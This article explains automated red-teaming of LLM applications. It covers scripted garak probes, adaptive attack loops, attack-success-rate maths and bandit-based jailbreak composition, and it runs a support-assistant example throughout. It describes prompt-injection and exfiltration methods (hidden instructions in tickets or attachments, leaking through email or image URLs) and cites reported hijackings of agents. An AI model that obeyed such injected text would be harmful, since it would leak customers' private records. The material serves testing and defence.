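# Adaptive attack chains and scripted probes in automated security testing of LLM applications

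## What an LLM application is and what an automated security test does

Automated security testing of LLM applications uses software to attack one's own application and find out whether an outsider could make it break its rules. The application contains a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text and can therefore answer questions, summarise documents or write commands. Companies now run LLMs inside customer-service desks, coding tools and email clients, where a weakness can expose private data or trigger actions nobody requested. Practitioners often call such testing "red teaming", a term borrowed from military exercises.

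Testing tools work in two main ways. A scripted probe sends inputs that its author fixed before the run, either as finished text or as templates with a list of values to fill in. An adaptive test chooses at least one later input based on what the target did earlier. An attack chain is a sequence of stages in which a later stage needs something that an earlier one obtained, such as a file name.

### From model to application

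A model on its own takes in text and returns text. An LLM application adds a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), documents fetched at run time, tools (functions the model can ask the software to run), and usually some memory, filters and permissions. In an agent, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes it, software reads the model's output, runs the tool call it finds there, and puts the result into the model's next prompt, which starts the loop again.

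Suppose a company's support assistant reads incoming tickets, searches internal documents for answers, and can send email. Before a test, the testers add a record to those documents for an invented customer, with an account number that occurs nowhere else. This record is a canary, a harmless marker that proves something crossed a boundary if it appears in the wrong place. The rule is that the canary must never leave the company.

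Suppose the model writes a sentence containing that account number. The sentence is harmless on the screen of a support employee who is allowed to read customer records. If the email tool sends the same sentence to an outside address, the company has leaked a customer record. A test of the model alone would log the same text in both cases.

The defect may also be outside the model. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a deliberately weak chatbot, built by a consultant at the security firm, with three mock tools: one for the weather, one that fetched SharePoint documents and one that sent mail. Ordinary users had permission to use only the weather tool, but no code enforced this. The application put each user's role before the message and relied on the model to act on it. One test message, supposedly from a new employee in procurement, requested a file of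 airline contract rates, and the chatbot replied with what it presented as the file's contents. A permission check in ordinary code would have prevented this whichever model the application used. Without that check, even a model with an excellent safety record would have been the only safeguard.

The damage a successful attack can do depends on the application's tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the support assistant, the worst case is an attacker searching every internal document and emailing the results to any address.

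### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Most of these attacks work because developer instructions and outside data reach the model through the same channel. Databases once had a similar problem, known as SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Developers solved it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the user's text as a command. David C argues that current language models have no equivalent guarantee, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. He thinks there may never be one.

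Prompt injection is an attack that gets an application to treat some of the text it reads as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that compete with the developer's. For example, a user might tell a recipe chatbot to forget cooking and write a poem about trains. If the chatbot writes the poem, the injection has succeeded, though it is harmless.

In an indirect injection, the instruction arrives in a document, email, web page or tool result, and the person who wrote it may have no access to the application. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate, so the recruiter is both the user and the victim.

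A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past the restrictions on what it will say. If a model trained not to swear produces a mild swear word after the user asks it to speak as a pirate, that is a jailbreak, even though it harms no one.

Sources disagree on how prompt injection and jailbreaking relate. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of application risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while NIST classes it as a direct prompting attack. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, insists that the two are different. The post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. Willison's distinction is more useful to a tester, because safety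 training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but sending an email is the support assistant's job and nothing about the act itself looks forbidden. A good score on a jailbreak benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether a ticket can make the assistant send the wrong email.

*MATRA* (2026), a threat-modelling study of AI agents, describes a very similar case, in which a malicious customer emails a support agent and hides instructions in an attachment to extract other customers' booking records. The attack succeeds only if the hidden text redirects the agent and the records get out. A sandbox without network access stopped the agent from sending data out through its command line, but the messaging tool ran outside the sandbox, so the agent could still send the records by email. It could also put them in the URL of an image, which would leak them when the chat program automatically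 fetched the image. The designers could not block the attacker's text because the agent's job is to read customer emails. The rule about the canary record therefore has to cover every route by which data can leave, including the assistant's ordinary reply to the ticket.

These attacks still work on current products. In 2026, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had tricked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into downloading and unpacking an archive while the agent ran in a mode meant to guard against injection. Rehberger puts the success rate at 80%.

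### The parts of a test

Whatever tool runs it, an automated test needs the same seven things.

| Part | Meaning | In the support-assistant test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The application in one exact configuration | The assistant with its model version, system prompt, documents, tools and permissions |
| Attacker goal | An event that would break a stated rule | The canary record reaches someone outside the company |
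| Input | Text that the attacker controls and the application reads | A support ticket |
| Response and tool trace | The reply, plus a log of every tool call and its arguments | The answer to the ticket, the searches, and the recipient and body of each email |
| Judge | Whatever decides whether the attack succeeded | A script that looks for the canary's account number in anything outbound |
| Attempt budget | The queries, retries, tokens or hours the test may spend | Twenty tickets per goal |
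| Report | The findings, with the evidence for each | The ticket, the trace and the judge's verdict |

The target includes the application's configuration because small settings change the results. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) include in this configuration the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. An assistant whose system prompt has been rewritten therefore counts as a different target in testing.

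The goal needs a written rule for what counts as a failure, since this differs between contexts, as Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) stress in their paper on the scanner garak. Tests of agents often pair the attacker's goal with a legitimate user task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with simulated tools. The agent receives a user task, and the data it must read for that task contains an instruction to do something else, called the injection task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. For the support assistant, the user task is to answer the ticket, and the injection task is to mail out the canary record.

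Testers can run all this without endangering anyone. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave their agents a canary secret and mock tools that only recorded each call, then compared matched clean and poisoned runs. The clean run is worth doing because it helps testers tell whether the injection caused a leak. If the assistant emails out the canary record when the ticket contains no attack, the company has a serious bug, but the injection didn't cause it.

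The tool trace is the part that tests of bare models lack, and leaving it out is risky. In NVISO's test a second language model graded the replies, and its stated reason for marking one as a failure was that the reply claimed to have retrieved the file. A model can make that claim without having called any tool. It can also call the tool and then write a polite refusal. For the support assistant the dangerous case is the second: a bland reply to the ticket, and an email already on its way. (The grader also overlooked one successful attack, and manual review cut the share of tests passed from 93.33% to 86.66%. Those percentages fit a run of just 15 tests.)

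*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), which tests agents that analyse databases, instead determines success from the run itself, using a separate judge script for each kind of goal. An attack meant to hijack the agent succeeds if the execution trace shows any unauthorised effect. One meant to waste resources succeeds if the run uses more than five times the tokens or time of a normal run on the same database. The canary makes this kind of check easy for the support assistant, because a script can search the outbound message for the account number. A script that looks only for the exact digits would miss an encoded copy.

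### Two meanings of attack success rate

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR, and it has two common meanings. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as typically the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, while warning that definitions vary. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates in fact give the share of attack goals achieved, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. With $n$ goals and up to $K$ attempts at each:

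$$\text{ASR per attempt} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

$$\text{ASR per goal} = \frac{\text{goals with at least one successful attempt}}{n}$$

The success rate per attempt can differ widely from the rate per goal. Suppose the testers set ten goals for the support assistant, such as ten different records to extract, and send twenty tickets for each. If 12 of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 6%. The rate per goal is 20% if all 12 successes fall on two of the records, and 80% if they are spread over eight.

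The rate per goal also rises with the budget, even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They also tested repeated attempts on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. In their main benchmark, 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak applied produced no successes. When they sent each request 100 times with the same wording, the stricter of their two judges for this experiment counted a success on half of the requests. The looser judge, which only checked that refusal phrases were absent, counted a success on all 50.

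Comparing the success rates of two attacks is misleading when one gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published result in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, the experimenters had drawn 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. They drew only one response per request for the second, so the two figures can't be used to tell which attack is better.

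The formula assumes a fixed $p$ across independent attempts, which doesn't always hold. CAISI tried five injection tasks against an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had the same 57% chance on each independent attempt, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. The average was lower presumably because some cases were far harder than others and stayed hard on repetition. In an adaptive test, the assumption of a fixed $p$ also fails because each attempt may build on the last.

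### Showing a weakness and measuring it

Testers run these tests for two purposes, often with the same tool. One is to show that a weakness exists, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof" when red teaming is used this way. It doesn't require a success rate. If one ticket gets the canary record sent to an outside address, and the trace confirms it, the company knows that the rule can fail. The testers can stop there, and they can also change tactics halfway or follow a hunch.

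The other purpose is to measure how often attacks succeed, for instance to see whether a new filter has helped. This requires a set of goals representing the attacks the company worries about, the same budget before and after the change, and a judge that errs equally on both versions. Hunches get in the way here, because if they lead testers to put more effort into the second version than the first, the two success rates are no longer comparable.

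A test of either kind that finds nothing is weak evidence that an application is secure. By the formula above, 100 independent attempts will miss a weakness with a 1% success rate about 37% of the time, and a real attacker may not stop at 100. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. A low success rate also doesn't mean a low risk. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to mailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, and an average over the five gives both the same weight. If the support assistant leaked one record per thousand tickets, its ASR per attempt would be tiny, but a company that receives a thousand tickets a day would leak about one record a day, which would be unacceptable.

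## How parameterised scripted probes work

Garak, an open-source scanner whose developers mostly work at the chip company NVIDIA, works mainly with scripted probes. Derczynski and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and modelled it on Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses, but garak sends prompts instead of packets. Its developers have changed it a good deal since then, and by October 2026 the garak command-line reference had reached version 0.17.2.pre1.

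### A run of garak

A run needs a target, which garak calls a generator. The target can be anything that takes text and returns text, such as a model at a provider's API, a Python function or a web endpoint. To test a deployed application, the tester supplies the endpoint's address, a request template that marks where the prompt goes, and the name of the field that holds the reply, as the garak configuration guide explains. If the company behind the support assistant points garak at its model provider instead, the test covers only the model. Garak then uses a placeholder system prompt instead of the company's, unless someone changes the default.

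Each probe is a piece of code that supplies a list of prompts for one attack technique, such as encoding or role-play. The central routine, printed in garak's *Writing a Probe*, creates a record for each prompt, runs the whole list through any transformations the tester has chosen, and then sends the prompts. Replies cannot change the list because it is complete before the first one arrives.

Garak calls the transformations buffs, which garak's *Buffs* describes as plugins that alter the interaction between probes and the target, for instance by paraphrasing or translating a prompt. Others convert the text to lower case or encode it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. By default, garak sends only the altered version, so a tester who also wants to send the original has to enable that option. Garak's reference notes that one buff translates prompts through DeepL,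 an online service. The same settings could therefore produce different texts a year later, so anyone planning to repeat the test should save the translations. The test is still scripted, because DeepL never receives the target's replies.

Detectors then score the replies from 0 to 1, and by default a score of 0.5 counts as a hit. Some detectors look for keywords and others are trained classifiers. Several can score the same replies. garak's *Reading the results* describes a 2023 run that tried to get profanity out of GPT-2, an early language model, and collected 20 replies. A keyword list of insults that refer to animals matched none of them, and a list of insults about mental disability matched three, so garak reported a pass for the first list and a 15% failure rate for the second.

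A harness connects these parts. According to the garak reference, the default harness runs probes in alphabetical order and scores each with the detectors its author recommended. An alternative runs every chosen detector on every chosen probe. Because the default order is fixed, findings from one probe don't influence what comes next. If a probe from the "dan" family (a well-known set of role-play jailbreaks) gets the target to disclose something useful, the "encoding" probes that follow won't use it.

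Garak writes every attempt to a report file during the run and marks each one as unsent, answered or scored. A separate hit log contains only the successful attempts, and a web page summarises the scores. The hit log is quicker to read, but an auditor needs the full report because it also shows the unsuccessful attempts.

The scoring has become more informative since the 2024 paper. By default garak now sends each prompt five times. (The README for version 0.15.0 still says ten, so anyone comparing two runs should set the number explicitly.) In garak's *Reporting*, the developers explain that the share of all replies that are hits understates the risk, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success. They therefore added a measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies to a prompt is a hit. If $c$ of $n$ replies to a prompt were hits, the standard estimate is

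$$\text{hit@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which garak averages over prompts. For a prompt with one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. This resembles the success rate per goal, except that it counts prompts, so a goal with thirty prompts weighs thirty times as much as a goal with one. Garak also gives confidence intervals when it has at least 30 results. Unless someone has measured the detector's error rates, those intervals assume that it makes no mistakes.

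### How parameters multiply a battery

A battery is a set of probes that testers run together. Suppose the testers of the support assistant write 20 ticket templates, each with a gap for the attacker's goal, and list 15 goals, such as 15 different planted records to extract. They apply six transformations: the original wording, lower case, Base64, a paraphrase and translations into two languages. They send each resulting text five times. The number of inputs is

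$$20 \times 15 \times 6 \times 5 = 9{,}000.$$

They contain 1,800 different texts, and the testers could print them all before contacting the assistant. Two more translations would bring the total to 12,000 without any new templates.

Garak's developers are now building this kind of multiplication into the tool. Its *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, which they described in July 2026 as experimental and incomplete, separates an attack's technique from its intent, the behaviour it tries to produce. For example, one role-play technique asks the model to imitate a fondly remembered relative, and garak can combine it with any intent on a list, from giving out product keys to producing hate speech. The developers also want to record what the target does when asked for the behaviour without any technique, for the same reason that testers of prompt injection do a clean run.

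Crossing every template with every goal and transformation makes the results easier to interpret. In the example, each transformation gets 1,500 attempts, each goal 600 and each template 450. If the Base64 tickets succeed more often than the plain ones, the testers can rule out goals and templates as the reason, because both groups contain the same ones. They learn much less about any single ticket, because one that works one time in ten would fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

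A large battery of probes can also test very few distinct ideas. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, has a scripted scenario modelled on garak's encoding probe. In the sample run in Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios*, the operator limited the dataset to one item and chose one encoding, and PyRIT still produced 20 encoded prompts. GPT-4o decoded and repeated the text in 90% of them. That rate covers only one text in one encoding, and sending 2,000 such variants would not make it more general.

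### Why a fixed dialogue is still scripted

A scripted probe can have several turns. Suppose the testers write three messages to the support assistant. The first asks about a late delivery, the second asks what details the company keeps about its customers, and the third requests the planted record. The software sends them in that order whatever the assistant answers. The assistant's answers will vary between runs, and the model reads them at the next turn, so the third message may work in one run and fail in another. The test is still scripted because none of the testers' messages depends on a reply.

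Fixed dialogues work poorly when the assistant's reply calls for an answer. If the assistant responds to the opening message by asking for an order number, the next scripted message doesn't answer the question. The assistant may then ask again, and the rest of the dialogue tests how it deals with a confused customer.

Testers can tailor a script to one application without making it adaptive. They can insert the company's name, write in the customers' language, use an encoding the application is known to accept, and refer to the email tool by the exact name the developers use. Language has become easier to vary. Derczynski and colleagues listed English-only probes as a limitation in 2024, but garak now has a setting for the target's language and can pass prompts to a translation service.

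Whether a test is scripted or adaptive depends on where the parameter's value comes from. A test is scripted if the tester copies a tool's name from the developers' documentation before the run. It is adaptive if the software queries the assistant for its tools during the run and puts the answer into its next message, even if that message is identical to the scripted one.

### What a fixed list is good for

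With a fixed list, the company knows what it tested. If the list has no Portuguese tickets, anyone can see that before the run and add some. But the run covers only what is on the list, and the list's length is a poor guide to its breadth. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, analysed ten widely used benchmarks by breaking down the internal activity of a Llama model into tens of thousands of labelled concepts. The benchmarks covered a few concepts heavily, including English football, and missed 314 (about 1%) entirely. The least covered concepts included keeping professional boundaries when asked to role-play. These benchmarks test subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and bias, so the figures don't carry over to security probes, but a set of security probes could easily be just as uneven.

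A scripted test also needs no second model to invent attacks, and the software can send many inputs at once because none has to wait for a reply to an earlier ticket. If the assistant takes two seconds per ticket, 9,000 single tickets take five hours one after another and 15 minutes with 20 running in parallel. The garak documentation recommends against parallel attempts for probes that use a language model to develop their attacks.

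Testers can also compare two versions of an application directly by sending both the same texts. The garak README shows the results of running its encoding probes against ChatGPT and an older GPT-3 model, text-babbage-001. ChatGPT was much more susceptible than the older model, which was susceptible to only two kinds of encoding, presumably because it couldn't decode the others. A company that upgrades its model could miss new vulnerabilities if it assumes that attacks that failed before will fail again.

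Derczynski and colleagues nevertheless call it pointless to treat garak results as a benchmark, because users configure each run differently. That is a good reason not to compare one company's score with another's. It is much less of a problem when a company keeps its own configuration fixed and compares this month's assistant with last month's. (The current reports do grade a target against other recently tested models, which is closer to benchmarking than the 2024 paper would suggest.)

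Auditing is easy too, since an auditor can check that every listed input was sent and can resend any of them. If prompts were transformed, the auditor also needs to know which original each one came from, and the garak reference advises developers of buffs to store the original attempt's identifier with each altered one.

### How fixed inputs lose their value

Attack texts become less effective over time. Providers update deployed models, sometimes from one day to the next, and a text that worked last month may fail today for reasons unrelated to the application's security. Derczynski and colleagues had this problem with the conversations they used to train garak's attack generator. The conversations had been public for some time, and other developers had used them to train models to behave better, so the training data of many targets probably already included them as examples of what to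 avoid.

Developers may also fit a defence to a known test, deliberately or not. A filter that blocks the exact wording of 20 public templates would give the support assistant a perfect score on those templates but do little against a customer who phrases the request differently. Paraphrasing the templates is an easy way to check for this. If the original tickets all fail but reworded ones succeed, the defence probably depends on the wording. Templates the developers have never seen are a stronger check, as long as they stay private.

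Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that "using a set plan can make an audit brittle" and that such a plan covers only a limited part of what someone could type into a model. They also exclude some weaknesses from the scope of their tool, garak, such as insufficient access controls and code execution in the wider system. A probe might have obtained the forbidden file from NVISO's chatbot, for instance, but its report would have recorded only a bad reply, and someone would still have had to find the missing permission check in the code.

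### A small battery for the support assistant

Suppose the testers begin with four templates: a plain request for the planted record, a ticket supposedly written by an employee, a complaint with an instruction hidden in the middle, and a ticket that quotes an invented earlier email. They combine each template with each of three goals, which are to make the account number appear in the reply, in an email to an outside address, or in the web address of an image. With two transformations (the original wording and one translation) and five repeats, this makes 120 tickets, each of which opens a new conversation.

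Before the assistant sends email outside the company, it drafts the message and shows a random six-digit code, which the customer has to send back to confirm. The table lists the parts of the application that these 120 tickets would reach.

| Part of the application | What the battery does there | Could a longer script reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering tickets | Every attempt passes through it | Already reached |
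| Internal documents | The assistant may search them, but none contains an attack | Yes, if testers plant documents beforehand |
| Email tool, before confirmation | The assistant may draft an email, but a detector that reads only replies can miss it | Yes, if testers log every tool call |
| Memory of earlier tickets | Empty, because each conversation is new | Yes, with a fixed series of tickets from one customer |
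| Functions for employees | Never used, since every ticket comes from a customer account | Yes, with a test account for an employee |
| Sending email after confirmation | Never reached, except by a lucky guess | No, because the code doesn't exist until the assistant issues it |

Most of the gaps exist because the testers left something out, and more scripting would close them. The gap at the email tool is easy to overlook. The battery runs against the real application with its tools, as Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide for developers of AI agents, recommends, but garak's standard web connection reads only one field of the reply, so garak would miss a call to the email tool. A generator can be any Python function, so the testers could write one that submits the ticket and returns the reply and the log of tool calls, and have a detector search both.

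A prewritten ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the right six-digit confirmation code, so testers using a fixed script would almost never see what happens after confirmation, however many templates they added. They could solve this with a few lines of software that copy the code from the reply into the next message, but the test would then be adaptive.

### Tools that combine scripted and adaptive tests

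Because a fixed plan is brittle, garak's developers added probes that react to the target. The 2024 paper describes one called atkgen, which uses a second language model to write the attacker's messages in a conversation with the target. Derczynski and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for this, using conversations in which people had got a model to produce toxic text, to write the next human message. During a test, the attack model reads the target's latest output and tries to push the target further towards toxicity.

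Derczynski and colleagues found that 26.7% of replies from OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta, were toxic, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4 and 1.0% for GPT-3.5. They give the number of conversations per model as 10 in one place and 20 in another. Each conversation had five replies, which makes 50 or 100 replies per model, so the two OpenAI models differ by only one or two toxic replies. The researchers did not run a fixed list of prompts on the same models for comparison, so the experiment shows that atkgen can elicit toxic text, but not whether reacting to the target helped.

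Atkgen has changed little since. The garak reference still lists a GPT-2 attack model with toxicity as its only goal, and the README describes it as a prototype. Atkgen would be of little use for the support assistant, because the concern there is a leaked customer record, which could appear in a polite email.

A newer probe, Agent Breaker, is much more relevant. According to the garak reference, it starts from a description of an agent's tools, or asks the agent for one. An attack model then looks for weaknesses in each tool, writes an attack, reads the result and tries again, by default up to five times per tool. Document search and email would therefore get at most ten attempts in total, compared with 120 tickets in the scripted battery. Each attempt starts a new conversation, so Agent Breaker can improve its wording but may not get past the confirmation code if the code expires with the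 conversation. The probe is off by default, so a company that runs a standard garak scan will not have used it.

PyRIT also offers both scripted and adaptive attacks. Its encoding scenario is fully scripted, with 17 encodings that it tests separately and cannot combine. It also has multi-turn attacks in which a second model reads each reply before writing the next message. Promptfoo, another open-source testing tool, offers fixed transformations such as Base64 and strategies in which an attack model revises its prompt after a refusal. If a company reports only that it has "run PyRIT" or "run garak", readers therefore can't tell whether the test was scripted or adaptive without the list of probes or strategies and their settings.

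## What makes a test adaptive

Two formulas make the difference between a scripted and an adaptive test exact. Let $x_t$ be the input at step $t$, $y_t$ the application's response (its reply and any tool calls), and $\theta$ everything the testers set beforehand, such as templates, goals and languages. In a scripted test,

$$x_t = f(t, \theta).$$

In an adaptive test, at least one input also depends on the history of inputs and responses:

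$$x_t = g(t, \theta, h_{t-1}), \qquad h_{t-1} = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}).$$

A test is adaptive when it uses the application's earlier responses to choose its next input. A program that only uses its past inputs, such as by skipping any ticket it has already sent, is not adaptive, because the testers could work out the whole sequence before the run.

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for conversations. A static attacker writes all its messages from the goal alone. An interactive attacker writes each message after seeing the earlier messages, the replies and, in some methods, a judge's scores.

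Testers can check whether a test is adaptive by giving the attack software fake replies. They fix the random seed, run the test once against the support assistant and once against a stub that refuses everything, and compare the messages sent. Any difference shows that the test is adaptive. If the messages match, testers can try a few other stubs, because some attacks react only to particular replies, such as one containing a confirmation code.

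### Four uses of the word

The simplest use of adaptation is to reword a request after a refusal. If the support assistant declines to discuss another customer's record, an attack model can rephrase the request as a billing question. How well this works depends on how well the attack model interprets the replies. Feng and colleagues found that before training, their attack model gave up on 35% of the turns where the target had refused outright. It kept attacking on 57% of the turns where the target had already complied but added a disclaimer. It also tended to repeat almost the same message, so a test that meets the definition of adaptive can still change very little in response to the target.

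Others call a test adaptive if it learns across many attempts. Each ticket may open a new conversation, but the results of the previous 500 tickets influence the next one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) divides such attacks into search-based attacks, which improve the prompts without changing the attack model, and reinforcement learning attacks, which train the attack model. A search leaves testers with prompts they can read, whereas what a trained model has learned is in its weights.

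Some researchers call a test adaptive if someone developed the attack against a known defence. This is design-time adaptation, and the test itself may be entirely scripted. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a fixed set of 120 "adaptive" queries against a defence that protects system prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote 30 queries of each of four types, and each type targeted a different part of the defence, such as the opening phrase it relies on.

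*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion over the word "adaptive" to two research communities. Machine-learning papers tend to call an attacker adaptive if it knows the defence, while security researchers tend to use the word for an attacker that refines its attack by repeatedly querying the target. The paper suggests calling the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". Only the second term describes adaptation at run time.

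Finally, a test can adapt by choosing a different stage. If the support assistant mentions that it searches internal documents, the software might stop rewording tickets and plant an instruction in a document instead. The rule for choosing the stage is called the test's routing.

| Practice | What changes between inputs | What drives the change | Run-time adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording after a refusal | The wording | The conversation so far | Yes |
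| Learning across attempts | The choice of wording, technique or goal | The results of earlier attempts | Yes |
| Choosing a different stage | The part of the application under attack | What earlier stages obtained | Yes |
| Attacking a known defence with a fixed set | Only what the testers planned | Knowledge of the defence | No |
| Random variation | The wording or combination | A random draw | No |
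| Repeating one input | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Random variation can look like adaptation in a test log, because the inputs keep changing in both cases. If a model paraphrases each ticket without access to the replies, the input is $f(t, \theta, \omega)$, where $\omega$ is the random draw, and it does not depend on the responses. If the same ticket is sent 100 times, only the replies vary. Both paraphrasing and repetition can find weaknesses, so an adaptive test may outperform a single scripted pass because it includes more varied inputs or more attempts.

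Adapting an attack at design time can also be more effective than reacting to replies. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-6 Astra with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, allowing one conversation per request. SEMA, an attacker that writes its whole side of the conversation in advance, succeeded on 26.4% of requests after training against the same model. X-Teaming, which revises its plan as replies arrive but had no such training, succeeded on 6.3%. TRACE, which had the training and also reads replies, succeeded on 3.8%. SEMA can accurately be called "static", but that label leaves out the queries used to train it.

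### Hard cases

A test that follows a fixed decision tree is adaptive, because the model's replies determine which messages it receives. *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents* (2026) describes a test with misleading notes designed to get a model to propose a harmful action, with three queries per case. The wording of each follow-up depended on whether the previous reply had complied, refused or given an invalid command. Such a tree has at most $1 + 3 + 9 = 13$ messages, so an auditor could read them all before the run but could not know which three the model would receive. This is about as little adaptation as a test can have, because only the category of each reply affects the next message.

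Prompts that a model generates once from the application's description are scripted. A model could read about the support assistant's tools and write 50 tickets tailored to the assistant, but none of the assistant's replies would have influenced them. If the testers then look at the results and ask for 50 more tickets like the ones that nearly worked, each batch is scripted, but the two together make an adaptive test. Testers therefore have to report where the test began and ended.

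A gradual conversation that someone wrote beforehand is scripted, like any other fixed dialogue, and Feng and colleagues' results give an idea of what this costs. On HarmBench, across five less heavily protected models, SEMA's seven-message conversations ended in success for 67% of requests on average. Counting a success at any turn raises the figure to 84%. For roughly one request in six, then, the target seems to have given the harmful answer partway through, and the script carried on until it no longer did. (Judging seven replies instead of one also gives the judge more chances to be wrong, which may explain some of the gap.)

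A fixed set of attacks produced by an adaptive search is the hardest case to classify. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), an attack model proposed a string, received its success rate on 20 test items and a few of the outputs, and tried again. The researchers ran 18 of these adaptive searches for every combination of task, target model and prompt format, then used the best string from each, unchanged, in a scripted test on a separate set of 60 items. A report on such a set should describe the search, because a string found this way is likely to be a much stronger attack than one somebody wrote quickly by hand.

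Many scripted tests also stop at the first success, so the replies determine whether a later input is sent, but not what it contains. Calling these tests scripted and stating the stopping rule is more useful than calling them adaptive, because the rule affects how many attempts each goal receives.

### The four-step attack loop

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a loop that they consider common to most adaptive attacks: Propose, Score, Select and Update. They used it to break 12 published defences. One round against the support assistant could go as follows.

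1. Propose: an attack model writes ten tickets that try to get the canary record emailed out.
2. Score: a ticket gets one point if the assistant searched for the invented customer, two if it drafted an email containing the record, and three if it sent the email.
3. Select: the software keeps the two best tickets.
4. Update: the software adds those two, with their traces, to the attack model's instructions for the next round.

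The Update step makes the test adaptive. Without it, the attack model would write ten more tickets with no information from the first ten, and the loop would only pick the best of a random batch.

Partial credit also matters, because if all ten tickets fail, Select can't rank them by a yes-or-no score. In Nasr and colleagues' search attack, a critic model supplied both a number and written feedback. When they attacked filters, they also passed the filter's confidence score back to the attacker. A real outsider might never see that score, just as a customer of the support assistant can't see whether it searched for a record. Testers can reasonably use such information to find weaknesses faster, but the resulting success rate then applies to an attacker who knows more than most customers.

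Very different attackers use the same feedback loop. Gradient methods use a model's internals to work out which tokens to swap. One well-known example takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. In one team's reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker model had five rounds per session and 32 sessions per sample, and its weights were updated using the results. People follow the loop too. More than 500 took part in a competition run by the same team, which offered 20,000 dollars in prizes and gave more points for shorter attacks. Contestants watched the agent's tool calls, kept the inputs that worked, and shortened them.

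Testers can also build knowledge of the defence into the attack loop, which combines run-time and design-time adaptation. One defence runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The search attack's success rate against this defence rose from 76% to 95% when the loop included knowledge of how the defence worked.

### Adaptive Instruction Composition

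*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clean test of learning across attempts. The Capital One team started from WildTeaming, an existing method that randomly picks a harmful request and one or more jailbreak tactics, then asks an attack model to combine them. Its 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics make about 672 million pairs. The team kept the same requests and tactics but replaced the random choice with a contextual bandit, which uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next combination.

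Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them has to divide the money between machines that have paid out and untried ones. A contextual bandit also has a description of each option, so it can apply what it learned from one option to similar ones.

1. The software draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic, and represents each text by ten numbers that reflect its meaning.
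2. A small neural network, with 2,201 weights, predicts how likely each combination is to succeed, and the software estimates how uncertain that prediction is.
3. The software draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution with that mean and uncertainty, and picks the highest.
4. An attack model writes a prompt from the winning combination, the target replies, and a judge model marks the result as a success or a failure.
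5. The network learns from the verdict. The software bars successful combinations from reuse, so further successes have to come from new ones.

The random draw in step 3 gives uncertain combinations a chance against ones with better predictions. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how long that chance lasts. In a simplified version with a single weight and equally informative trials, the variance after $m$ trials is

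$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + m}.$$

After ten trials, the standard deviation is about 0.30 if $\lambda = 1$ and 0.03 if $\lambda = 0.01$. A combination with a predicted success rate of 20% would outscore one at 50% about a quarter of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and almost never with $\lambda = 0.01$. Zymet and colleagues call the bandit with $\lambda = 1$ "subtle". Their "aggressive" bandit used $\lambda = 0.1$ against Mistral-7B and $\lambda = 0.01$ against two Llama models.

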